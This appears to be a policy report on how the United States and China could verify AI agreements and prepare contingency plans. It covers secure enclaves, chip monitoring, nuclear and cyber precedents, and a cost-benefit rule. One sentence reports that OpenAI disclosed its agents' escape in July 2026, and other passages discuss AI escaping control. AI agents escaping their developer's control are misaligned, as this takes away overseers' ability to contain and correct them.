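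A secure enclave can protect both secrets. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the computer's operator cannot read them. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, used one in a pilot that they reported in November 2026. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The developer and the tester approve the software that the enclave will run. Either may hide sensitive parts of its code, but the enclave restricts those parts to functions that cannot send data out.
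2. The chip signs a hash of the software actually running, and each party checks that it matches what they approved.
3. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, over encrypted connections.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall results and shuts down.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, was tested on private safety questions from an industry consortium and from Singapore's AI safety institute. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing such results in a registry, so that users could confirm they are using the model that passed.

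An enclave protects the secrets only if the chip maker and the computer's operator do not work together to break it. In the pilot, Google ran the computers and Nvidia supplied the AI chip. A Chinese tester would have little reason to rely on two American companies that answer to the same government. The hardware may also have unintended flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this type in 2024.

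A jointly guarded facility would reduce the need to trust a supplier. In Baker and colleagues' version, the tester provides and guards the chips, so the developer cannot rig them. The developer controls everything that leaves the building, including data, staff and radio signals, so the tester cannot steal the model. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data center that both countries would build and secure together. Nobody has yet built one for this purpose, and the two governments would have to agree on where to put it.

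The developer could still bring a safer model to the facility than the one it uses elsewhere. Inspectors could catch this by sampling answers the developer had given its users and checking whether the tested model gives the same answers to the same requests. A cheater could once blame mismatches on tiny rounding differences between chips. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the results usually match exactly if the developer records its hardware, its software and how many requests the chip handled at once.

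Cankaya also reproduced the results of several Nvidia chips in software, so an inspector would not need the same chips. But an expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips this way takes about 10,000 times as much computing, which limits it to very small samples. Someone would also have to repeat the software work for Chinese chips.

### Whether a training run stopped or stayed within a limit

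A government's claim that something is not happening anywhere in its territory is the hardest to check. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the chips do the work their owner declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the known data centers do anything else? Are there any hidden data centers?

A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be noticed. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation in a known data center but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the government would build a hidden one, and the chance of catching it would be little better than 20 percent.

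Inspectors could use records of chip use to check known data centers. The operator would declare each job and keep the data behind it. Devices on the cables would record hashes of the traffic, and power meters would show roughly how hard the chips were working. Inspectors would then pick jobs at random, rerun parts of them on computers they trust, and check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were.

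An operator could try to hide messages in ordinary traffic or run extra work that the power meters are too imprecise to detect. Cankaya and colleagues' device blocks some of these methods by rewriting parts of the traffic and changing its timing. It also lets the operator see everything the inspector receives, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Because the device sits where the data center connects to the outside world, it could stop an operator from secretly sending out a newly trained model, but it would not directly stop the training.

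A complete pause is easier to check than a limit. Barnett describes a last resort in which each country turns off or disconnects its AI chips and lets the other's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The inspectors would not need to see any code. But a pause would also shut down the AI services that hospitals and businesses use, so governments could probably tolerate it only briefly.

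*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes prohibiting training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. If one advanced chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about a month. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors enforcing this limit would therefore have to find projects smaller than those methods can reliably detect.

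Hidden data centers are the largest gap in verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chip use apply only to chips that inspectors already know about. To find the rest, inspectors could trace chips from the factory to the data center, visit suspicious buildings, and compare satellite images with electricity supplies. Finding these chips would be especially difficult in China, because smuggled chips leave few records. Both countries might also refuse to open military sites. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections, but thinks leaders are unlikely to accept them for AI today.

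A secret project also needs people. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google credited 1,254 to the first Gemini models. Inspectors could interview employees, and governments could protect and reward those who report violations. A state could respond by using a small, closely watched team, and AI that automates research will make small teams more capable. Chinese employees would take a great risk by speaking to foreigners unless Beijing had formally exempted them from its secrecy and counter-espionage laws.

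National intelligence is the only method here that a government can use without the other government's consent. Satellites can detect construction and heat, and intercepted messages or a human source might reveal what a building is for. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A president deciding whether to extend a pause by a month could accept much more doubt, because a mistake would do far less harm.

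### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it could show | Main way to cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol, run separately | How the other side tests | False or selected results | Usable once the two sides agree on a text |
| Secure enclave | A score, without exposing the model or questions | Compromised chips, or a substitute model | Trask and colleagues' pilot on one commercial model |
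| Joint testing facility | The same, with less trust in suppliers | A substitute model | Not yet built |
| Devices outside the chips | How known data centers use their chips | Hidden sites, or work too small to notice | Perhaps several months to deploy, according to Harack and colleagues |
| New features inside chips | The most detailed record of chip use | Flaws or secret functions in the design | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues |
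| Inspection of switched-off chips | That known chips are idle | Hidden chips | Little new technology, but a difficult political decision |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Loyal or frightened staff | Relatively little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| National intelligence | Large construction projects and some secret plans | Concealment and false leads | In use |

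Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months applies to devices made under favorable conditions, and they acknowledge many unanswered questions about installing such devices on a large scale. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Both reports date from July 2025. A year later, Barnett still thought that chip monitoring had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, so the experiments of 2026 have not yet changed the overall assessment.

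If a chance to cooperate came this month, officials would have to check each other's claims mainly with methods that need little new equipment. They could exchange test protocols, question each other's specialists, and perhaps visit a few data centers. This would be enough for a short technical exchange or a brief pause at named sites, but not for a lasting limit on training.

The cost of monitoring may also determine how long an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six. The leader then has less time to respond and has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs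 half as much, cooperation lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the two countries never agree at all. Gan assumed many of the inputs, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why cheaper monitoring tools could matter as much as goodwill.

### Calls to build the tools now

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the U.S. government to support work with other countries on technical tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter,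 according to the Center for American Progress.

The think tank turned the idea into an agenda for the September talks. It asked for an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", and a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organizations to discuss pacing. The group would also explore a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. The two countries would promise to publish their research on keeping AI under control, and their presidents would issue a joint statement. The agenda is mainly about holding talks and does not specify which verification tools to build. Neither government has announced a working group on pacing.

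Chinese commentators have their own reasons to want verification. The think tank cites a post in which China's state broadcaster argues that Washington must first prove any rules work equally well against American companies, and that those companies should undergo outside audits. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington could offer the results as evidence, though Beijing would have to trust the auditors.

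Some engineers have started working on verification without waiting for either government. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot in which Amodo is attaching network monitors to a rack of Nvidia chips and rerunning the chips' computations. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring methods and publish the results, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in demand for verification, but independent attacks are the right kind of test. Beijing would have more reason to trust the methods if Chinese engineers could attack them too.

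### What nuclear monitoring shows

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. They estimated the size of a test from its seismic waves. But the rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carried those waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was.

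In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. By July, American scientists were taking measurements in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended testing, and when it resumed in 1987 it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions, so the stations could not verify the treaty. But they gave both sides better data on the local rock and showed that the Soviet Union would allow American instruments near one of its most secret places.

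The governments took the next step themselves in the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own site while the other's scientists measured the explosion. One method calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The scientists could compare this result with the seismic readings. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

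The scientists had tested their methods before the politicians settled the final rules, and a contingency plan for AI should aim for the same order. But even after decades of research on seismic detection, more than four years passed between the first American station and a working treaty. Relations also improved greatly in those years, so the experiments alone do not explain the outcome.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear tests shake the ground, while a dangerous AI model leaves no comparable signal. Nuclear inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons, but no instrument can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

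The objection is right about a model's behavior and about copies, but it is weaker for large training runs. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, along with buildings, electricity and hundreds of staff. Inspectors can look for all of these, but they will have less to find as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a project that once needed 1,000 chips for a month would need about 110 at the slower rate. At the faster rate, one chip could finish it in about eight days.

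American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar limit in 1963. They banned the nuclear tests that each side could already observe but left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections to detect them. Negotiators on AI could likewise start with a pause at the largest known data centers, and leave smaller projects and the deletion of models until inspectors have some way to check them.

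## Whether preparing is worth its costs and risks

Washington and Beijing would have to pay for glossaries, emergency licenses and monitoring tools before they knew whether they would ever use them. Preparation also takes up the time of scarce specialists, and a badly handled plan could expose secrets, give Beijing something to bargain with, or lead officials to believe they are safer than they are.

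### Four premises

The case for preparing anyway depends on four claims:

1. A window for talks may open at short notice.
2. Officials cannot improvise the necessary work once it opens.
3. The work keeps its value while nobody uses it.
4. Preparing does not weaken a country's competitive position.

Recent history supports the claim about short notice. In April 2025, during a trade war, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argued that Trump's focus on making deals might create unexpected openings to work with Beijing on AI's dangers. Thirteen months later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks.

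However, a meeting of presidents may not lead to anything useful. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. McGuire wants the United States to tighten export controls until China needs an agreement more than it does now. If that strategy worked, it would also end in a negotiation, and American officials would need draft terms and ways to check compliance. McGuire's objection is also much stronger against limits on models than against exchanging warnings during an attack on both countries, because such an exchange requires little good faith from either.

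The May 2026 summit is some evidence that officials cannot improvise. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group expected no major deals from it, partly because the two sides had not prepared enough to work out the details. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies complained that the only groundwork was one hurried meeting in Paris. Both were writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts.

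The best counterexample to the need for advance preparation is the 2015 agreement on cyber theft, which senior officials negotiated in a hurry before a state visit. Governments can evidently reach an agreement quickly when their leaders want one badly enough. But they still need time to clear engineers for secret work, license companies to share tests, and build monitoring devices that skeptical experts have tried to fool. Preparation should therefore focus more on people, permissions and equipment than on the wording of joint statements.

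The third premise is only partly true. Contact lists and model tests soon go out of date, but a glossary lasts for years with small corrections. Some preparation is also useful even if the Chinese government never makes contact. For example, American officials who have decided which office may release a technical warning can use that decision to warn Canada or Australia.

Skeptics dispute the fourth premise most. Work that a government does alone, such as clearing staff or drafting a notice, gives a rival nothing, but a shared building or joint research program gives it a chance to learn. Publicity has drawbacks too. Liu, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection, thought that repeated talk in Washington of several Trump–Xi meetings might have weakened American bargaining power by showing how much the administration wanted them. The premise is therefore easiest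 to defend for quiet work at home, and harder to defend the more a measure depends on Chinese participation or public announcements.

### A decision rule with invented numbers

These premises can be combined into a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a window opens in a given year, G the extra gain from being ready when it does, C the yearly cost of preparing, and H the expected yearly harm that preparing causes. A government should prepare if

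p × G > C + H

G includes only the difference that readiness makes. If the two governments would have exchanged the same repair for the hospitals without preparing, but half a day later, G is the damage done during that half day.

The table applies the rule to a glossary with a contact list and to a joint facility that would let each side test the other's models without copying them. All figures are illustrative.

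| | Glossary and contact list | Joint testing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a window in a year (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Gain from being ready (G) | $500 million | $3 billion |
| Expected gain (p × G) | $25 million | $150 million |
| Yearly cost (C) | $2 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm (H) | $1 million | $200 million (a 10% chance of a $2 billion leak) |
| Cost plus harm (C + H) | $3 million | $300 million |
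| Result | Prepare | Do not build yet |

The glossary is worth having even for someone who is very pessimistic about relations, because it pays for itself as long as the chance of a window is above 0.6 percent a year, or about once in 170 years. For the facility, doubling the chance of a window to 10 percent would only bring it to break-even. But if better security cut the yearly chance of a leak from 10 percent to 2 percent, the expected harm would fall to $40 million, and the facility would be just worth building even if the chance of a window stayed at 5 percent. With these numbers, debate about the facility should focus less on whether Beijing will become friendlier and more on whether anyone could steal a model from the building.

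The calculation so far assumes that Beijing answers. If it answered only one time in four, the glossary's expected gain would fall to about $6 million, still twice its cost and harm. If the chance of a window were also only 1 percent, the expected gain would be $1.25 million, less than the cost and harm. A skeptic can therefore reject even the cheap measures, but only by believing both that windows are very rare and that Beijing won't answer during most of them.

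An advocate can also manipulate the rule by imagining a bigger disaster. Raising the gain to $9 billion would justify the facility without any improvement in security. Officials should ask how much of the disaster their readiness would prevent, since a testing center does nothing for a hospital already under attack.

A government could also design the facility now and build it only if relations improved. Suppose the design work costs $5 million a year, reveals nothing sensitive, and would let the two countries open the facility a year sooner, which would be worth $300 million. With a 5 percent chance of relations improving, the expected gain is $15 million, so the design work is worth its cost even though building now is not. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a similar sequence for talks, in which a working group starts with low-cost information sharing and moves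 on to closer technical and political cooperation.

Nobody knows the values of p or G, and preparation may change them. Leaders might be more willing to talk if they knew competent people were ready, or they might put off talking because a plan already existed. The rule is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter than for calculating a precise answer.

### Whether the 2015 cyber agreement held

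The value of any plan that includes promises depends on whether Beijing keeps them. The closest precedent is the agreement that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the two sides also agreed to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline.

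The United States applied pressure first. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Obama was about to impose sanctions on Chinese state companies and senior officials, which would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington. According to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

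The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company that studied 182 break-ins at U.S. targets by 72 Chinese groups. The number of active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* reports that the number was just over 30 by early 2015 and around two dozen before the two presidents made their agreement. On these figures, roughly 70 percent of the fall came before the agreement.

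Diplomacy may have achieved more than the last 30 percent of the fall, since the indictments and the threat of sanctions may have caused some of the earlier decline. But Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, also points to Xi's campaign against corruption, which discouraged officers from using state resources for private crime, and to a reorganization that brought military hackers under central control. Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, examined FireEye's figures and other data and concluded that the agreement was probably not a turning point but played a significant part in speeding up the decline. Chua also saw signs of a genuine Chinese effort to comply.

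FireEye could have missed attacks. Porter, who was the company's chief intelligence strategist, admitted in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (2017) that Chinese hackers might have become stealthier or moved to victims without outside protection. But FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, and Porter thought it almost impossible for theft to have continued at its old level without any company noticing. FireEye also had a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes its report of a decline more believable.

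Chinese hacking continued. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which found that Chinese attacks on Russian defense, nuclear power and aviation targets almost tripled between January and July 2016. Porter observed that attacks on political and military targets in Asia increased and that hackers still stole health records and information useful in business negotiations from American companies. According to Fortune (2016), an Obama administration official told Reuters in June 2016 that the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

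By 2018 security companies were again reporting Chinese attacks on American businesses. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said in the same remarks, reported by Reuters, that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of hacking. Beijing may never have meant to give up commercial theft, and may have simply taken diplomatic credit for a reorganization it had already planned, which moved the work from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have stopped for a time, then seen little reason to keep its word once the Trump administration had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The evidence does not settle which is right, but it suggests that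 a narrow agreement with Beijing can reduce bad behavior for two or three years when China already has its own reasons to change, faces a believable threat, and knows that outsiders are counting violations. RAND researchers were somewhat more optimistic in 2025, and advised Washington to seek limits on cyber competition because public accords and private understandings can change what China does.

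A promise about AI would have some of the same weaknesses. The 2015 text banned theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying, and Segal and Laskai note that it might not have covered attacks on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses. Frontier models have both kinds of use, so a government that stole one could claim a national security purpose. Outside monitoring would also be less complete, because security companies can count attacks on their customers but cannot see a training run inside a Chinese data center. Planners should therefore count on only a few years of benefit from any AI promise and choose measures that deliver most of their value early.

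### American skeptics

McGuire led U.S.-China AI policy on the National Security Council staff under Biden, and his doubts come partly from that experience. He believes Beijing sees AI safety talks as a way to get technology and would treat any limit on its models as arms control, which it deeply distrusts. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire calls the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons sensible but probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI where both countries would willingly give up the advantage.

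McGuire, an advocate of tighter export controls, estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States and that much tighter controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months. Other experts dispute the diplomatic effects. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Triolo, the industry analyst who favors a crisis mechanism, warning that openly denying technology to China would make technical talks harder. Brundage and Werner think that export controls have slowed China but only delay its getting very powerful AI. McGuire still accepts a narrow dialogue, so he disagrees with supporters of contingency planning more about chips than about whether to talk.

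Foreign Affairs' *How America Can Stop Getting Played by China* (2026) is more hostile to the whole approach. In 1993 President Clinton made China's favorable trade status conditional on progress in human rights. Beijing largely ignored the conditions, but Clinton renewed the status a year later. The article sees the same pattern in the October 2025 truce between Trump and Xi, in which Washington accepted nonbinding promises after China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. It calls stability with a communist dictatorship "a fantasy".

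In both cases the United States tried to pressure China and then backed down. A contingency plan does not depend on such pressure, and the sender of a technical notice loses little even if the recipient is dishonest. The article's warning that officials can come to value a dialogue for its own sake is more relevant. A diplomat whose career depends on keeping a channel open may be slow to report that the other side is abusing it.

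### Chinese skeptics

According to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Chinese officials fear that Washington could use AI safety as it has used national security, to justify blacklists and export controls. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but in the same remarks he objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

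A Chinese official could be suspicious of even the harmless-looking parts of a contingency plan. A shared list of dangerous incidents might later help Washington justify sanctions on a Chinese developer whose model appeared on it. Shared testing standards could embarrass Chinese companies. Thorbecke cites research by Concordia AI showing that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported the results of any safety evaluation alongside a release over the past year.

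The two countries may also disagree about whether trust must come before cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, explains that Western officials tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for any cooperation. To the Chinese side, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology with a country it deeply distrusts can look riskier than doing nothing.

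This is a serious problem for a plan meant to work without trust. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's security center, still favors limited cooperation, because an AI system that escapes control could harm both countries whatever their relations. Suitable subjects include crisis communication channels and exchanges about accidents. Americans could make these easier to accept by writing identical duties for both sides and promising not to use an incident notice as evidence in a sanctions case. Chinese skeptics would probably doubt the promise, but they could first watch whether Washington kept it in a minor case.

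### Former officials who want to see what China is doing

Several former American officials value the talks even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the U.S. embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility" into where Chinese AI is going. Chow reports that Chu also asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

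Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worked to keep the United States ahead in AI and says that intense competition is why the two countries need diplomacy. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he calls it "deeply irresponsible" to race ahead without discussing the risks.

The two arguments partly conflict. If Chinese delegates think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will share less and assume that any accident they report will go into an intelligence file. Regular talks give each side insight into the other even without a crisis, so the decision rule should count that insight as a benefit. But each government has to disclose something to learn about the other, and officials who want a working incident channel should keep intelligence collectors off it.

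### Risks and safeguards

The main technical danger is capability spillover, which officials can limit by deciding item by item what to release. Intelligence can leak in less obvious ways. An American delegate who asks about a cooling failure at a particular Chinese data center reveals that someone is watching it. Written questions reviewed by an intelligence officer are much safer than free discussion, but slower. Both delegations should test only models that are already public until each country's own experts have tried and failed to steal from a joint facility.

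The two governments need a rule on trading chip controls for safety cooperation before talks begin, because pressure for such a trade comes from both countries. Singer says that Washington should reject any deal in which it relaxes chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in Domino Theory, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them for a safety pact. That trade might be worth discussing at a summit, but not during an emergency, when hospitals are failing and the side that needs help less can demand more in return. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda. To enforce that, each government could assign chips to a different negotiator and instruct its incident staff to end any call in which the other side makes help conditional on trade.

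Beijing might also use talks to buy time. Liu thinks many Chinese policymakers expect competition to sharpen again after the U.S. midterm elections or after Trump leaves office, and want calm until then so that China can strengthen its position. Hsiao thinks both countries are buying time, with Washington looking for other sources of rare earths while China tries to end its reliance on American technology. Delay helps whichever country makes better use of it. A contingency plan that puts no limit on American research or export controls gives Beijing no extra time. A pause on training could, so any pause should have a fixed end date and a way for either side to check that the other is complying.

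Many voters and members of Congress would see cooperation with China as weakness. RAND's *Stabilizing US China Rivalry* acknowledges this view but argues that a more stable rivalry can serve both sides and is essential for avoiding war. The political problem shows in the administration's own conduct. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments were holding talks on guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them. Before the May summit, members of Congress had introduced a series of bills to close loopholes that might help China catch up.

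A conservative case for planning avoids much of this difficulty. A column in Townhall (2026), published as Trump arrived in Beijing in May, proposed continued competition with guardrails only against the use of AI in weapons and against AI that escapes control. It called this the strongest position the United States could take. Bessent has similarly argued from strength, saying he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. An administration could keep its export controls, brief the leaders of both parties in private, and say openly that a plan exists while keeping its contents secret. Complete secrecy would be a mistake. If a reporter discovered a hidden arrangement with Beijing, it would look far worse than one Congress already knew about, and allies would reasonably ask what else Washington had agreed to.

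False confidence may be the hardest danger to notice. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties that disappointed the countries that obeyed them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for about a decade, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely after the others had organized their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. The institute supports talks and crisis channels but opposes signing limits on AI, because it thinks nobody can tell whether a rival is complying.

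The two examples are better arguments against limits than against an incident channel, since a country gives up no weapons by receiving a warning. Yet a channel can make people careless. A hospital director who hears that Washington and Beijing have an emergency plan may postpone buying backup systems, and a president may take a bigger risk at sea. Dialogues have been suspended and calls have gone unanswered before, so every plan should assume that Beijing may not reply. At least one exercise should include a call that nobody answers, and officials should tell the president how many hours of damage the country could absorb on its own.

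Plans also become outdated. McGuire says that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, models become eight times as capable at hacking in a year, which would make an alarm threshold set at the start of the year close to useless by the end. Thresholds based on harm, such as the number of hospitals out of action, stay useful longer than thresholds based on test scores. The draft texts, like the decision memo, should expire after a year.

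The last risk is that cooperation never comes and the effort is wasted. The cheaper measures require little money. Private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings that helped produce the existing glossaries. Specialists are scarcer than money, and an engineer who spends a month drafting notices for Beijing loses a month of testing American models. Planners can reduce the loss by starting with work that would be useful anyway, such as faster incident reporting at home. They can also set a date, perhaps two years ahead, to review the parts that depend on China. If Beijing has not named a contact point, joined an exercise or answered a test message by then, the United States could keep the glossary and the duty roster and send the rest of the staff back to their laboratories.
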